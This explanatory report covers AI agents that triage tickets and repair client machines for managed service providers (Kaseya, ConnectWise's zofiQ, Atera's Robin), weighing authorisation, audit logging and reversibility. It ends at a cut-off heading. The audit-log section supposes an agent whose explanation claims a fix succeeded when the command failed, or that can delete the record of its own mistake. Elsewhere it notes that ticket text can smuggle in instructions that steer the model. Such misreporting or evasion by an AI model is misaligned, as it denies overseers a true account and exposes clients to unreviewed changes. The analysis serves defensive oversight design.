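# AI agents that run clients' computer systems for managed service providers: from recommending fixes to executing them

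## How managed service providers work, and what changes when software carries out the fix

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs other organisations' IT systems under contract, usually for many clients at once. Its staff install updates, monitor backups, reset passwords and answer support calls. They work mostly remotely, through management software connected to every client's machines. In 2025 and 2026 the makers of that software began selling AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to reach a goal. Some of these agents carry out repairs as well as suggest them. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a technician's time, but a bad repair has already changed a client's system by the time anyone reads about it. It therefore matters what an agent may change, who authorised the change, what record remains, and what happens if the change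 was a mistake.

### The provider, its clients and its tools

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and cybersecurity authorities in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand define a managed service provider (MSP) broadly in a joint advisory, *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*. By their definition, an MSP delivers, operates or manages IT services for customers under a contract, such as a service level agreement. The customers range from operators of critical infrastructure to small firms, and many hire an MSP to avoid employing more IT staff of their own. Customers usually give the provider a trusted connection into their network and privileged access to their systems.

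Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), commissioned by the British government, used company websites and public registers to count 12,867 active MSPs in the UK in March 2025, with about 344,000 employees. Most of the revenue goes to 321 large providers. The study found no universal definition of an MSP and used one with four parts: the service goes to another organisation, it relies on network and information systems, it consists of continuing support, administration or monitoring, and it involves a connection or access to the customer's own systems. Because of that access, an MSP's mistakes can affect its clients' systems.

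An MSP works mainly through two kinds of software. Remote monitoring and management software (RMM) watches client devices and can run commands, scripts and updates on them. Professional services automation (PSA) is the MSP's business system, which holds its tickets, contracts and billing. If the RMM shows that a machine is short of disk space, the MSP can look in the PSA to see whose machine it is and what the contract covers. A monitor in the RMM can raise an alert and open a ticket in the PSA, but only if someone has turned that option on. Datto's *Monitors*, a manual page for an RMM product that Kaseya sells, warns that alerts and tickets are entirely separate and that an alert alone does not reach the PSA. With the option off, the RMM can make automatic repairs that leave no record in the PSA, which the MSP uses to bill and answer to the client.

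Many clients share one installation of this software, and each has a separated area inside it, its tenant. The separation keeps clients apart from each other. It does much less to limit the MSP, whose technicians work across all of them. In Datto's RMM a technician can apply a monitor to a single device, to a site or to the whole account, and that choice sets the blast radius, meaning how many systems or clients one action can affect. (Criminals used the same breadth of reach in 2021, when they got through one Kaseya product into as many as 1,500 companies.)

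Commands arrive through a small endpoint program on each managed device. Vendors call this program an "agent", but it is separate from the AI agents that now send it instructions. Datto says its program monitors the device, deploys patches, creates alerts and tickets, runs scripts and scheduled jobs, and opens remote connections. It runs as NT AUTHORITY\SYSTEM on Windows and as root on other systems. Datto states in its *Security Q&A* that nobody can change this, because the program has to make system-level changes without stopping at the Windows permission prompt. According to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*, the Windows account has extensive privileges on the machine, including administrator rights, and acts as the computer itself on the network.

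This fits poorly with least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, which CISA and its partners urge MSPs and their customers to follow. The program that restarts a print service can also wipe a disk, though the restart doesn't require that power. Datto sets limits before commands reach the device. It recommends giving staff as few permissions as possible, and it designed its programming interface so that outside software cannot delete devices or manage scripts. An AI agent needs limits at the same point, because little on the device will block a command that comes through the endpoint program. Those limits have to be in the execution layer, which is the part of the platform that turns a chosen fix into a real command, including the permissions and checks around it.

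### From fault to fix in seven steps

A repair has the same seven steps whether a person or software does it: detect the fault, diagnose its cause, propose a change, authorise it, execute it, verify the result, and undo the change if it was wrong.

When one document fails to print and others pile up behind it, a monitor that checks only whether the print spooler (the Windows service that handles print jobs) is running can miss the problem, because the service may still be running. Datto's software can instead count the jobs waiting at a named printer and raise an alert when the number stays too high for several minutes. This detects the problem but not its cause, which could be a damaged document, a hung service, or a printer that somebody switched off. Diagnosis is largely a matter of choosing among the remedies Microsoft lists for a stuck queue, which escalate from canceling the jobs to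 restarting the spooler, then stopping it and deleting every file in the spool folder, and finally restarting the printer and the PC.

Suppose the technician proposes restarting the spooler. Authorisation takes a moment because the technician has standing permission for such fixes, and the endpoint program then executes the command. To verify the fix, the technician checks the job count again or, better, asks the user whether the page printed. There is nothing to undo, as the spooler is back in its normal state. A more drastic fix, deleting the spool files, cannot be undone because it destroys every waiting job, including those of colleagues who print through the same machine. Everyone affected has to print again, though in most cases the documents themselves still exist.

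Suppose instead that a server is slow and the proposed fix is a restart. The command is about as short as the one for the spooler, but the diagnosis also has to establish what else depends on the server, which hardly mattered for the printer. If the server is a domain controller, which checks sign-ins for a Windows network, a restart can lock out people all over the company. Microsoft's *Domain members fail authentication when domain controller is shut down* describes how a computer can pick a controller that is already shutting down, fail to sign in, and then fail again on later attempts. Its remedy is to stop the Netlogon service before the restart. If the server hosts virtual machines (whole computers simulated in software), the restart interrupts those too. On Microsoft's question forum, a respondent to Takami Chiro's *Correct procedures to deal with VMs when rebooting the hosts* (2023)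 explained that the host saves their state and starts them again by default, but advised moving a domain controller to another host first. The proposal now has to specify the order of the steps and the time of night to run them, and the person who authorises it ought to know whether the client has a late shift.

When a fix restarts a server, the endpoint program on it stops too, and until that program starts again the MSP cannot tell a slow restart from a failed one. Even a server that comes back may not be working. In April 2025, *Windows Server 2025 domain controllers may lose connectivity after reboot* (Stabz, 2025) passed on a warning, confirmed by Microsoft, that these controllers could load the wrong firewall profile after a restart and drop off the network. Administrators could reconnect them by restarting the network adapter, but had to repeat this after every server restart, according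 to Cyber Security News' *Windows Server 2025 Restart Bug*.

No command reverses a restart. Unsaved work is lost, and if the server stays down, the MSP can only restore it from a backup or send someone to fix it. Datto can kill all of an MSP's running jobs or shut down an entire RMM platform, but these emergency stops only prevent further commands and don't undo one that a server has already carried out. The main difference between the two repairs is their reversibility, meaning whether, how fully and how quickly anyone can undo them, which can't be judged from the length of the command.

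### Four ways to divide the work

People and software can share these steps in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who picks the change | Who authorises it | With the stuck queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software advises | A person, from its suggestions | The person who does the work | It suggests a spooler restart and a technician carries it out |
| It acts after approval | The software | A person, every time | It prepares the restart and waits for a click |
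| It acts alone within an approved list | The software, from the list | A person, once, in approving the list | It restarts the spooler at 3 a.m.; if that fails, it hands the case to a technician |
| It chooses its own actions | The software | Nobody, for that particular change | It writes its own command to empty the spool folder |

Escalation means handing a case to a person, as in the third row. One product can fit several rows, for example by acting alone on printers but waiting for approval on servers. A vendor that calls its product "autonomous" could mean any row except the first.

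Researchers in the neighbouring field of automated network and cloud operations use a similar scale. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) define each level of autonomy by the tools a system may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass before writing, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. They also separate the power to draft a change from the power to apply it. This is the line between the first two rows above, and most of the risk enters when a system can apply changes. Their levels run from a read-only assistant, through an analyst that queries tools and a planner with limited write powers, to a controller that keeps changing a system and checking the results.

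The survey, whose search ran to August 2026, found 13 operational systems that the researchers could place on this scale: one assistant, seven analysts and five planners. Four of the planners had executed changes within set bounds, mostly in test environments. Bilal and colleagues found no system with broad, independently assured control at the top level, and no evaluation that followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback. Companies do not disclose many such systems, and these findings are not evidence about any particular RMM product. They do suggest that an MSP choosing an agent will find much better published support for its diagnoses than for its ability to reverse its changes.

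### What a script's author decides and what a model decides

Managed service providers have long used software that makes repairs without asking. *Fixing a Down Windows Service with Automation*, written by a former MSP technician for the RMM maker NinjaOne, shows how to set up a repair for a crashed print spooler. A technician picks the service to watch, the state that counts as a fault ("Down"), a ready-made script for starting or stopping services, and the action "Start". The software then restarts the spooler whenever it goes down, at any hour, on every device under that policy. In this setup, the alert stays on the dashboard until the service is running again, in case the script fails.

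Datto offers much the same as a tick-box, with limits in case the automation goes wrong. A response script does not run while an alert is already open, and the RMM disables most kinds of monitor on a device once they raise more than 60 separate alerts in an hour. Kaseya's *Alert details now include component response details* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the alert also shows which script ran and its output.

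Such a script already acts alone, within an approved list of one action. But its author set the trigger and the command in advance, so anyone can read it, try it on a spare machine and form a good idea of what it will do on the next thousand. An AI agent makes part of that decision when the fault occurs. A model reads the alert or the user's complaint, infers a likely cause, and then selects a script or writes a command. The spooler script doesn't select its action, so it falls outside Bilal and colleagues' definition of an agentic system, which keeps track of its state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval along the way.

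An MSP gains mostly in diagnosis. A script that waits for a service to stop won't help when the print spooler is running but stuck, whereas a model can start from a complaint that nothing has printed since lunch and work through Microsoft's troubleshooting steps. In exchange, the MSP loses predictability. Bilal and colleagues list wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence and manipulated prompts among the new kinds of failure, and they point out that the free text in tickets and runbooks (written repair instructions) can contain instructions that steer the model. An MSP's tickets come largely from its clients' employees, who may paste in anything. Under the survey's rule, untrusted material such as chat logs and outside documents may suggest a hypothesis but must not drive a change without an independent check.

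### Does approving the list approve the choice?

IT departments had rules about who may change what long before language models. The best known belong to ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* describes the purpose as getting as many changes as possible to succeed, through proper risk assessment, correct authorisation and coordination. ITIL distinguishes three types of change. A standard change is routine, low-risk and well documented, so the organisation authorises it in advance. It does not "require a new assessment each time", according to Metro State's university guide, *Change Enablement*. A normal change needs scheduling, assessment in proportion to its risk, and a decision by a designated change authority. An emergency change must happen as soon as possible, for instance to end a major incident, and Boston University's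 *Engineering IT Change Management* allows staff to document it afterwards.

Restarting a print spooler works well as a standard change. Restarting a domain controller would ordinarily be a normal change, though an MSP and its client might reasonably agree to treat a monthly restart as standard if it follows a fixed procedure in a fixed window.

An agent's approved list closely resembles a catalogue of standard changes, so there is a fair case that anything the agent does from the list is already authorised. Help-desk technicians choose among standard changes all day without a board approving each choice. ITIL 4, as Metro State describes it, also encourages organisations to move authorisation away from central boards and towards peer review or automated testing.

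An approved script may be used in ways the approval did not cover. Uniandes' *Change Types*, which uses an older ITIL wording, says a standard change has an accepted procedure for "a specific change requirement". BMC, a maker of IT management software, describes a standard change as well understood and fully documented. Someone must recognise the requirement before the procedure is used. Until now a technician did that, or a script's author did it beforehand, but a bare list of scripts leaves out that judgement. NinjaOne's ready-made script will start or stop whichever service the user selects, so a single line on an approved list could cover both starting a print spooler and stopping a client's database. Datto's scripts accept variables of up to 20,000 characters, so an approved script could run with long inputs that nobody reviewed. Several approved actions in a row can also add up to a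 change that no one assessed as a whole.

So the choice is probably pre-approved only if the entry on the list names the circumstances as well as the command (for example, this service, on this class of device, after the queue has been stuck for ten minutes) and something other than the model checks that those circumstances hold. If the entry names only the command, the MSP has in effect made the model a change authority, which it may accept for printers.

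The client may not be, and the client owns the machine. CISA and its partners want contracts to state which responsibilities belong to the MSP and which to the client. A contract that leaves routine repairs to the MSP's discretion does not, on its face, settle whether the MSP may let a model make those decisions.

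## Kaseya and ConnectWise: what is sold as execution and what the software does

Kaseya and ConnectWise each sell MSPs both an RMM and a PSA. In the last week of April 2026, a day apart, both companies announced AI that carries out work instead of only suggesting it. The AI agents they offered then mostly filled in fields on support tickets and did not repair clients' machines. ConnectWise has since added an agent that works on machines, but it prompts a technician to approve the fix.

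### What Kaseya launched in April 2026

On 28 April, Kaseya (2026) presented a platform with an "execution layer" that triages tickets, contains threats, verifies backups and optimises workflows "without manual intervention". Kaseya says its competitors give technicians recommendations, while its own platform executes the action, validates the outcome and learns from it. An MSP could reasonably take this to mean that the software restarts a stuck print spooler at night and checks that the printer works.

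The launch's only new AI agent was Ticket Triage, which sorts incoming tickets. Kaseya said it was generally available that day to customers on the Ultimate tier of Autotask, its PSA, and that agents for IT operations, cybersecurity and backup would follow. Kaseya also released a security monitoring product that automatically contains attacks, so its statements about threats referred to an actual product, but containing an attack is different from repairing a fault.

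Kaseya's documentation describes a slower release. According to the manual page *Ticket Triage assessment*, customers would get the agent in phased groups from May, and early access required a training webinar followed by a wait of at least a week. The title of the product page *Digital Specialist for Ticket Triage* (2026), dated the day before the launch, ends in "Early Access". On that schedule, probably nobody outside the beta test could switch the agent on when Kaseya called it generally available.

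Ticket Triage can set a ticket's priority, issue type, sub-issue type, queue and responsible technician. It infers these from the ticket's text and the MSP's past tickets. For each field, the MSP chooses "None", "Suggest" or "Auto-apply". Under "Auto-apply", the agent fills in the field itself if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise only suggests a value. The default threshold is 95 out of 100, which the MSP can change. An MSP can't assume that a score of 95 means the agent is right 95% of the time without comparing scores with results. It can do this by leaving the agent on "Suggest" for a few weeks and counting how often its staff reject a high-scoring value.

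The settings can also conflict. If one workflow rule has the agent suggest a value for a field and another has it fill in the same field automatically, Kaseya's software follows the automatic rule. A manager who adds a suggest-only rule for an important client may find that an older, general rule still lets the agent write to that client's tickets.

At the launch, Kaseya quoted a customer, Koos Ligtenberg of Advisor ICT, who said that 20 to 30% of the firm's tickets are miscategorised and that Ticket Triage would remove up to 80% of those errors. At best, that would leave 4 to 6% of all tickets miscategorised. The 80% is an expectation from early testing, not a result from daily use. The press release uses "will" to describe the agent eliminating the errors, while the product page uses "could". ITPro's *Kaseya shifts from AI ‘insights’ to autonomous action with new agentic platform* reported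 Kaseya's claim that the process can cut billing and routing errors by up to 80%, which made one customer's expectation sound like a property of the product.

Another tester, Vitis Technologies, reported about 98% accuracy in issue and sub-issue types within a week. Neither firm said how many tickets its figure was based on.

Seven months after the launch, Kaseya had still not released its repair agents. It promised an "Agent Center" for 2027, with AI agents that it builds, tests and stands behind, in a company statement published by ITWeb in November 2026. Fairfield (2026), in *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills*, reported that Kaseya's chief executive, Rania Succar, described it as a major part of the 2027 roadmap. Meanwhile, Kaseya had released MCP servers, which are connectors that let an MSP link an outside AI model to its Kaseya products. To showcase them,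 Kaseya chose a customer, Matt Seeds of the Australian MSP Inspired IT, whose rule was that "AI finds and suggests and people make the calls". Kaseya had criticised its competitors in April for offering much the same arrangement.

### How much MSPs have automated

Kaseya also surveyed more than 1,000 MSPs worldwide (*AI Emerges as the Key to Scaling MSP Operations*, 2026), and 53% said they use AI to automate IT tasks (*2026 State of the MSP report*, 2026). That answer covered ticketing, patching and monitoring together, so the figure doesn't show how many firms let AI change clients' machines and how many only let it sort tickets.

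Asked separately how much of their workload they had automated in the last two years, 9% of MSPs said nothing new, 55% up to a quarter, 28% about half, 8% about three quarters and 1% nearly everything. These figures include ordinary scripts, so AI agents do at most this much of the work, and probably much less.

Only 13% of the MSPs named AI and automation services among their three main sources of revenue. For 2026, 59% expected AI to eliminate tedious tasks and 34% expected it to increase security risks. The share reporting difficulty hiring skilled technicians rose from 9% to 16% in a year, which helps explain the interest in AI. Kaseya sells the automation it asked about, but its survey results are more modest than the claims it made at launch.

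### zofiQ from the trigger to the log

ConnectWise acquired its agents by buying zofiQ, a Toronto company that had built them on ConnectWise's PSA. ConnectWise (2026) promoted zofiQ on 27 April with the slogan "Doesn't Just Assist, It Executes". The product's manual, which begins with zofiQ's *Start Here*, is detailed enough to follow what happens to a ticket.

A new ticket triggers the agents. A manager can limit the trigger to certain boards (the PSA's lists of work), ticket statuses and client companies, but by default most agents run on all boards. The agents run in a fixed order. The first identifies the client company, and the others then set urgency and priority, choose the board, find the contact person, select the service agreement, assign a technician and finally tidy the summary line.

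Each agent may change only certain fields. The first agent can change only the company. In zofiQ's *Board, Type, SubType, Item Agent (ConnectWise)*, the manager enables each of the four fields separately. The agent that selects the service agreement doesn't replace an existing value unless the MSP allows overwriting, according to zofiQ's *Agreement Agent (ConnectWise)*. These limits apply least privilege on a small scale and don't depend on the model's judgement.

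The manager can add instructions in ordinary English, which zofiQ calls standard operating procedures. Its example gives top priority to every ticket from Company A. The model has to interpret these instructions, and zofiQ's *Company Agent (ConnectWise)* says that in rare cases an agent does not follow one that applies, typically because the ticket is ambiguous. An exclusion list is therefore a more reliable way for an MSP to keep the agent away from one client, because the agent does not evaluate tickets from companies on the list. However, the list works on the company name that the ticket carries when it arrives, so a ticket from an excluded client can still get through if it comes in under a placeholder such as "Unknown".

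zofiQ strongly encourages a dry run before an AI agent goes live. The manager pastes in the number of a real ticket and clicks "Run Workflow" to see what the agent would change, without altering the PSA. If the changes look right, the manager can switch on "Update PSA" and run the workflow again, which writes them to that one ticket.

A handful of dry runs will catch a badly configured agent but not an occasional error. If an agent gets 2% of tickets wrong, the chance that it handles 20 random tickets without an error is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, an MSP would need to test about 150 tickets, pasting in each ticket number separately.

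The agent then goes live when a switch is turned on. It evaluates each new qualifying ticket once, usually within three minutes, and writes its changes without human approval. If a person is editing the ticket at that moment, the agent stops and leaves it alone. This prevents conflicting simultaneous edits, but the agent can still change a ticket shortly before or after a technician works on it.

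zofiQ's agents process at most ten tickets a minute. When more arrive than they can handle, they take the newest first and may skip some of the older ones, which they do not retry later. Somebody has to find those tickets and sort them by hand. zofiQ defends this as a way to keep the agents on tickets that still matter for live deadlines. But tickets tend to arrive in bursts when something large has broken, and the oldest tickets in the burst are the first reports of it. If a client's mail server fails and 60 people write in within two minutes, the agents may well skip the earliest and perhaps most useful report. It then waits in a queue for a person, as every ticket did before the MSP bought the software, which is harmless only if people still watch that queue.

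The agent's log records the date and time of each run, the ticket number, the fields the agent updated and the model's explanation of its decision. The PSA keeps its own audit trail of the changes.

### The Oversight Agent

In its April press release, ConnectWise also introduced the Oversight Agent, which it presented as the source of "governance and accountability" in the system. The company said this agent continuously monitors tickets, service deadlines and the other agents' activity, and flags risks and inconsistencies. An MSP worried about a live agent making mistakes overnight would want this kind of monitoring.

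The agent described in zofiQ's *Oversight Agent (ConnectWise)*, a manual page updated five weeks earlier, has the simpler job of finding neglected tickets. Twice a day, at 13:00 and 21:00 UTC, it emails a list of tickets that have passed a deadline in the client's service agreement or will pass one in less than an hour. It is read-only, so it can't make anything worse. But the manual describes only checks on deadlines, not on whether another agent set a field correctly. ConnectWise may have added such checks between March and the press release, though the manual doesn't mention them.

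The timetable also limits advance warnings to deadlines that fall within an hour after each scheduled report, which covers two hours of the day. A ticket due at 15:00 has two hours left when the 13:00 report goes out, so the report omits it, and by the 21:00 report it is six hours late. A manager can request a report at any other time, but has to remember to ask.

Using the Oversight Agent to supervise the other agents has a further weakness, because it takes each deadline from ConnectWise's PSA rather than recalculating it. If the priority agent marks a failed server as a minor request, the ticket may get a longer deadline, and the Oversight Agent will not list it until that deadline is near. The report is still useful for finding tickets that the agents skipped in a burst, but it leaves out any without a service deadline.

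### Who approves a repair

ConnectWise's April press release lists only ticket triage, routing and administrative tasks. In June, ConnectWise (2026) renamed the zofiQ agents "ConnectWise AI Agents" and made them generally available after a limited release. In July, ConnectWise's *The Reactive Support Era Is Over* (2026) described the whole platform as "one intelligent execution layer", but the agents still mostly interpreted, routed and documented requests.

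Repairs to machines came later. ConnectWise's *Building technology around the outcomes MSPs and IT Teams need* (2026), a company article from September, describes two demonstrations. In one, a user could no longer send email, and the AI assistant traced the problem to a corrupted Outlook data file. The technician asked the assistant to write a repair script, then connected to the user's machine and fixed the problem. In the other, an AI agent inside the RMM ran diagnostics, found the cause, chose a script from an existing catalogue, filled in its parameters and asked the technician to confirm.

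On its later product page for this agent, ConnectWise writes, "Your team approves fixes." It is therefore selling an agent that chooses the change while a person authorises it. A buyer who took the April slogan, "It Executes", as a description of repairs would have been wrong about who authorises them, although the slogan does fit the agents it came with, which write to tickets by themselves. Asking for confirmation before changing a client's machine is a sensible design. The product page still leaves some doubt, because it elsewhere describes the agent applying "the approved fix", which could mean a fix from a list that the MSP approved earlier. The September demonstration supports the reading that a person approves each fix.

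In that demonstration, the agent could also set up a monitor for the same fault on all endpoints. ConnectWise mentions a confirmation before the script runs on one machine, but none before the agent sets up the monitor on all of them. A monitor that only watches does little harm beyond false alerts, but one that triggers an automatic response could spread a mistaken repair to every machine it covers.

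ConnectWise supports its case with customers' results. Escalations from junior to senior technicians fell by 86% at Fusion Computing, by 28% at Starport's first-line desk and by 20% at Peak Global Solutions. ConnectWise advertises a reduction of more than 80% on its product page, which is close to the best of the three results. Techzine reported that two other figures, a 45% cut in resolution time and 30 to 40% fewer tickets, came from ConnectWise's own model of an MSP with about $3 million in annual managed services revenue.

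None of these figures measures how often an agent wrote a wrong value. Fewer escalations could mean that junior staff solve more problems, or that nobody noticed when tickets needed a senior engineer. An MSP would need to check a sample of closed tickets to find out which.

### How a wrong ticket field can do harm

Changing a ticket's priority replaces one value in the MSP's record of a problem. The client's computers keep running, and a technician can restore the old value in seconds if someone notices the change. A command to a machine that the client's staff depend on may be irreversible, like the server restart or the deletion of the spool files. A dry run is also more informative for a ticket, because the proposed value is most of the outcome. For a server restart, it can show the command but not whether the server will start up again.

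Still, people and other software act on what the ticket contains. zofiQ's *Urgency Impact Priority Agent (ConnectWise)* sets how quickly an MSP should respond, so a wrong value can leave a company without email for an afternoon. The service agreement on a ticket affects the bill and the deadline. A mistake by zofiQ's *Dispatch Agent (ConnectWise)* can block half an hour in the wrong technician's calendar while the client waits for someone who can help, and the wait may do more harm than the lost half hour.

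The company field is the most dangerous one to get wrong. Many MSPs could have a workflow that emails the client when a ticket arrives, and zofiQ warns that if its agent picks the wrong company, this could expose the ticket to another customer. It recommends that these MSPs remove customer information from the messages or turn the agent off. In the same warning, zofiQ says the agent is up to 99.9% accurate. At that rate, the agent would still misassign about three tickets a month at an MSP that receives 3,000, and one might contain a password or the name of an employee the client is about to dismiss. The MSP would need to dry-run about 3,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error.

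Changing the company back does not recall the email or fully restore the ticket. In ConnectWise's PSA, any change of company resets the contact to the new company's default, so a technician who corrects the company must also look up who originally asked for help. The company agent runs only once and will not look up the original contact. Later agents may already have chosen a priority, an agreement and a technician based on the wrong client, so someone has to check those choices too.

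A changed field can also trigger automation that the MSP built years ago. Some MSPs have workflows that change a ticket's status whenever its board changes. zofiQ correctly points out that the MSP's workflow makes this status change, not zofiQ's agent directly, but the workflow runs because the agent changed the board. If such a workflow started a script on a client's machine, an agent with permission to edit only tickets could cause a repair that nobody requested.

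### What an audit log must hold

To sort out a case like that, an MSP needs an audit log, a record of who or what took each action, when, on which system and under whose authority. ConnectWise says in its September article that anyone who runs an AI agent needs to know what it did, why, what information it accessed and whether it had permission. The columns in zofiQ's log cover what the agent did on a ticket and why. Reconstructing a change to a machine, such as the restart of a stuck print spooler, takes more information.

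| Question | What the log must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The exact command and its parameters, the device, the client and the time | A restart of the spooler service on one named PC at 03:02 |
| Who authorised it? | The account that acted, the rule or approval in force at the time, and the person behind it | The AI agent's own account, under a rule that the service manager approved in March |
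| What was the evidence? | The alert, the ticket text and the readings that the model received | 14 jobs waiting for ten minutes |
| What was the result? | The command's output and errors, and a separate check afterwards | The service is running and a test page has printed |
| What would undo it? | The state before the change | The service was already running, so there is nothing to restore |

The agent needs its own account because with a shared one, the audit trail doesn't show who acted. zofiQ has the MSP create a separate security role and account for its software in ConnectWise's PSA, so the audit trail can distinguish the agent's edits from a technician's as long as nobody else uses that account. The rule the agent followed needs a date or version, because managers rewrite instructions and the current wording may differ from what the agent had when it acted. When one change triggers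 another, both entries need a common reference. Otherwise an investigator who sees a board change and a status change a second apart has to guess whether they are connected.

Kaseya's Ticket Triage records its changes in the ticket's history, along with any rationale it provides, and zofiQ's reasoning column is more detailed. Technicians can check the facts cited in these explanations, such as the sender's address when it is given as the reason for choosing a company. A string of odd explanations may also reveal that a written instruction is unclear.

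But the model generates the explanation, which can read well and still be wrong. It may omit the phrase in the ticket that led to its decision, or say that it restarted the spooler when the command failed for lack of permission. The execution layer can record the command and the reply without relying on the model's account. If the explanation and the record disagree about what happened, the MSP should trust the record.

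If a restart command finishes without an error, the command record shows that Windows accepted it, but not whether anyone can print. An empty print queue afterwards could mean that the waiting documents printed or that the agent deleted them. The record shows whether the agent ran a command to delete them. But if the agent can edit or delete entries in the record with the same permissions that it uses for repairs, a mistaken command can destroy the evidence of itself, so the MSP needs to keep a copy where the agent cannot write.

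## Atera's Robin: an agent that changes users' machines without a technician

Atera, a company in Tel Aviv, sells an agent called Robin that talks to a client's employees directly and can repair their computers without a technician, whereas ConnectWise's agent asks a technician to approve a repair. Robin works through Atera's own RMM and ticket system. Atera launched it in 2025 as Autopilot and renamed it in 2026. At the launch, chief executive Gil Pekelman said in CRN's *Atera CEO On Autopilot Platform* that if a printer broke, the software would check the spooler, restart the service and tell the user it was fixed, all in under a minute. In a written Q and A after an online event in 2026, Atera said that MSPs can buy Robin, though it is best suited to organisations with more than 500 employees.

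### One request from start to finish

Suppose a client's employee cannot print. She describes the problem in a chat opened from an icon on her Windows taskbar, or by email, Slack, Teams or the support portal. According to Atera's manual page *Robin*, Robin can work on her computer only if someone has assigned it to her in Atera's software. The assignment identifies which machine she means by "my computer". If the machine is offline or unassigned, Atera says, Robin gives written advice and uses cloud services instead, or may not respond.

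Robin then runs diagnostics on the machine. A language model reads each result and chooses the next step, which may be another check or a change. Atera's examples of changes are clearing a queue, restarting a service and freeing disk space. Robin can read the state of the machine immediately, but the employee normally has to verify her identity before it changes anything. She enters a mobile number and then the code she receives by text message, and Robin runs the action. Atera waives this step if a technician assigned the device to her from the management console.

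If the fix fails, Robin may try something else or escalate to a technician, who receives the whole conversation, the diagnostics and their results. If the employee stops answering, Robin sends a reminder. After a further wait, it either escalates or marks the problem as resolved, according to the settings page of Atera's *AI Center*.

Robin's log appears to be a fairly good record of what it did. In June 2026, Atera said in its security FAQ that the log holds the user's request, Robin's reasoning and the action or code it executed, all under a technician ID used only by Robin. The list doesn't include the result or the state of the machine beforehand. Atera had removed this answer from the FAQ by November, but it still promises a record of every conversation and action in its product overview. According to Atera's *Release Notes* (2026), the audit log has also shown since July who changed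 Robin's workflows and connections, and for which client. For a repair made in May, before that change, an MSP might be able to find the command Robin ran but not who had rewritten the instructions behind it.

A successful repair may leave no ticket, because Atera turns a chat into a ticket only when Robin escalates it. The repair still appears in Atera's logs, but technicians work from the ticket queue. If Robin restarts the same print spooler four times in a week, nobody may notice that the printer needs replacing until someone checks the logs.

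### What the MSP can set

| Setting | What the MSP decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Which clients can use Robin | Which built-in actions Robin may take there |
| Approved software | Which programs employees can install by asking | Whether this employee needs the program |
| Scripts enabled for Robin | Which of the MSP's own scripts Robin can run | When Robin picks one |
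| Target | Whether a script runs on users' devices, a domain controller or one specific device | How many people the script affects there |
| User confirmation | Whether a script waits for the employee to agree | Whether the employee understands the question |

Activation is the broadest of these, since it makes Robin available to a client and also switches on Atera's helpdesk program on all of that client's Windows devices. An MSP can exclude particular email addresses from Robin. Atera recommends doing so for the address where employees report security incidents, so that a suspected phishing message goes straight to a person. The exclusion covers only email, so someone whose address is excluded still gets Robin when they open a chat.

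Approved software comes closest to an ITIL standard change. Each entry on the list is one program from a known source, employees can't get anything outside the list, and a technician can usually uninstall a program that turns out to be a mistake. Scripts vary much more. To let Robin use one, a technician turns on one switch for AI assistants in general and another for Robin, then chooses where the script runs.

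The choice of target deserves the most care. In the manual, a single menu sets whether a fix runs on one employee's PC or on a domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins and holds the user accounts of a Windows network. Some fixes, such as unlocking an account, have to run on the domain controller because the account is stored there and not on the employee's PC. But a program with full system rights on that server can in effect change any account in the company. A script that unlocks one account is harmless if it receives the right name, but a carelessly written script that resets passwords could lock out everyone if it receives the wrong input.

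Atera says Robin uses the highest administrator rights only in limited, approved scenarios, with human approval as an option. An MSP shouldn't rely on human approval alone. It can also write the script to accept exactly one account name and refuse administrators' accounts, which limits the damage whatever Robin passes to it.

### Who approved the built-in actions?

In the same Q&A, someone asked how customers control what Robin may do. Atera replied that Robin can only perform actions "pre-approved or whitelisted by your IT team".

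Atera's manual, however, says that Robin manages its built-in diagnostics and actions itself, and that they work as soon as an employee has an assigned device. The customer controls the additions to these: installable software, its own scripts, connections to other products, and Playbooks, which are workflows a technician describes in ordinary language. Atera has also removed the settings tab for self-service actions and tells administrators there is "nothing to turn on per action".

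Atera's Italian settings page, apparently an older version, still has the tab. The tab let an MSP choose which clients' employees could sign out of, lock, restart or shut down their computers and reset their passwords or cloud sign-in settings. One switch covered all these actions, so even then an MSP could not allow restarts but forbid password resets.

Both statements could be true if activating Robin for a client counts as approving every action built into it. That approval would mean little, because Atera advertises "hundreds of built-in actions" on one page and thousands of possible actions in the Q and A, and few administrators will have reviewed them one by one. The set can also grow, since Atera says that Robin's capabilities improve continuously without the customer doing anything. An MSP that activated Robin in June may by December have "approved" actions that did not exist in June.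 Perhaps the Q and A was only about the customer's own scripts. It is accurate for those, because Robin can't use a script until somebody enables it.

The June FAQ can be misread in a similar way. Atera explains there that when Robin generates or recommends a script, a person must review and enable it before Robin can use it. Robin can then use the script without further involvement from the technician. Atera calls this "mandatory technician approval for high-risk scripts and code", which sounds as if a technician approves each run.

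During a chat, the employee with the problem seems to be the one who approves risky actions. Atera announced in July 2026 that Playbooks no longer pause for the end user's approval before a high-risk or critical action, because Atera treats the Playbook itself as the authorisation. A technician who wants a person to agree first has to add an approval step. The rule is defensible for a workflow written for one specific fault, but Playbooks that technicians wrote before July, expecting the pause, may now run without stopping for approval.

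To reconcile Atera's two statements, an MSP would need the complete list of built-in actions, with each action's risk rating and the inputs Robin can vary. It would also need to know whether it can block an action for a single client, such as restarting the computers at a hospital's reception desk, and whether Atera announces new actions before they go live. Atera says Robin can run remote commands, which could mean a fixed set or any command the model writes. The MSP should therefore ask whether Robin can write its own command when nothing on the list fits. If it can, the approved list doesn't effectively limit what Robin does, and Robin belongs in the row of agents that choose their own actions.

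The Q and A also mentions rollback and says actions can be "reviewed, reversed, or escalated". Atera would have to specify which actions can be reversed, since some, such as a restart, cannot.

### How a permitted fix goes wrong

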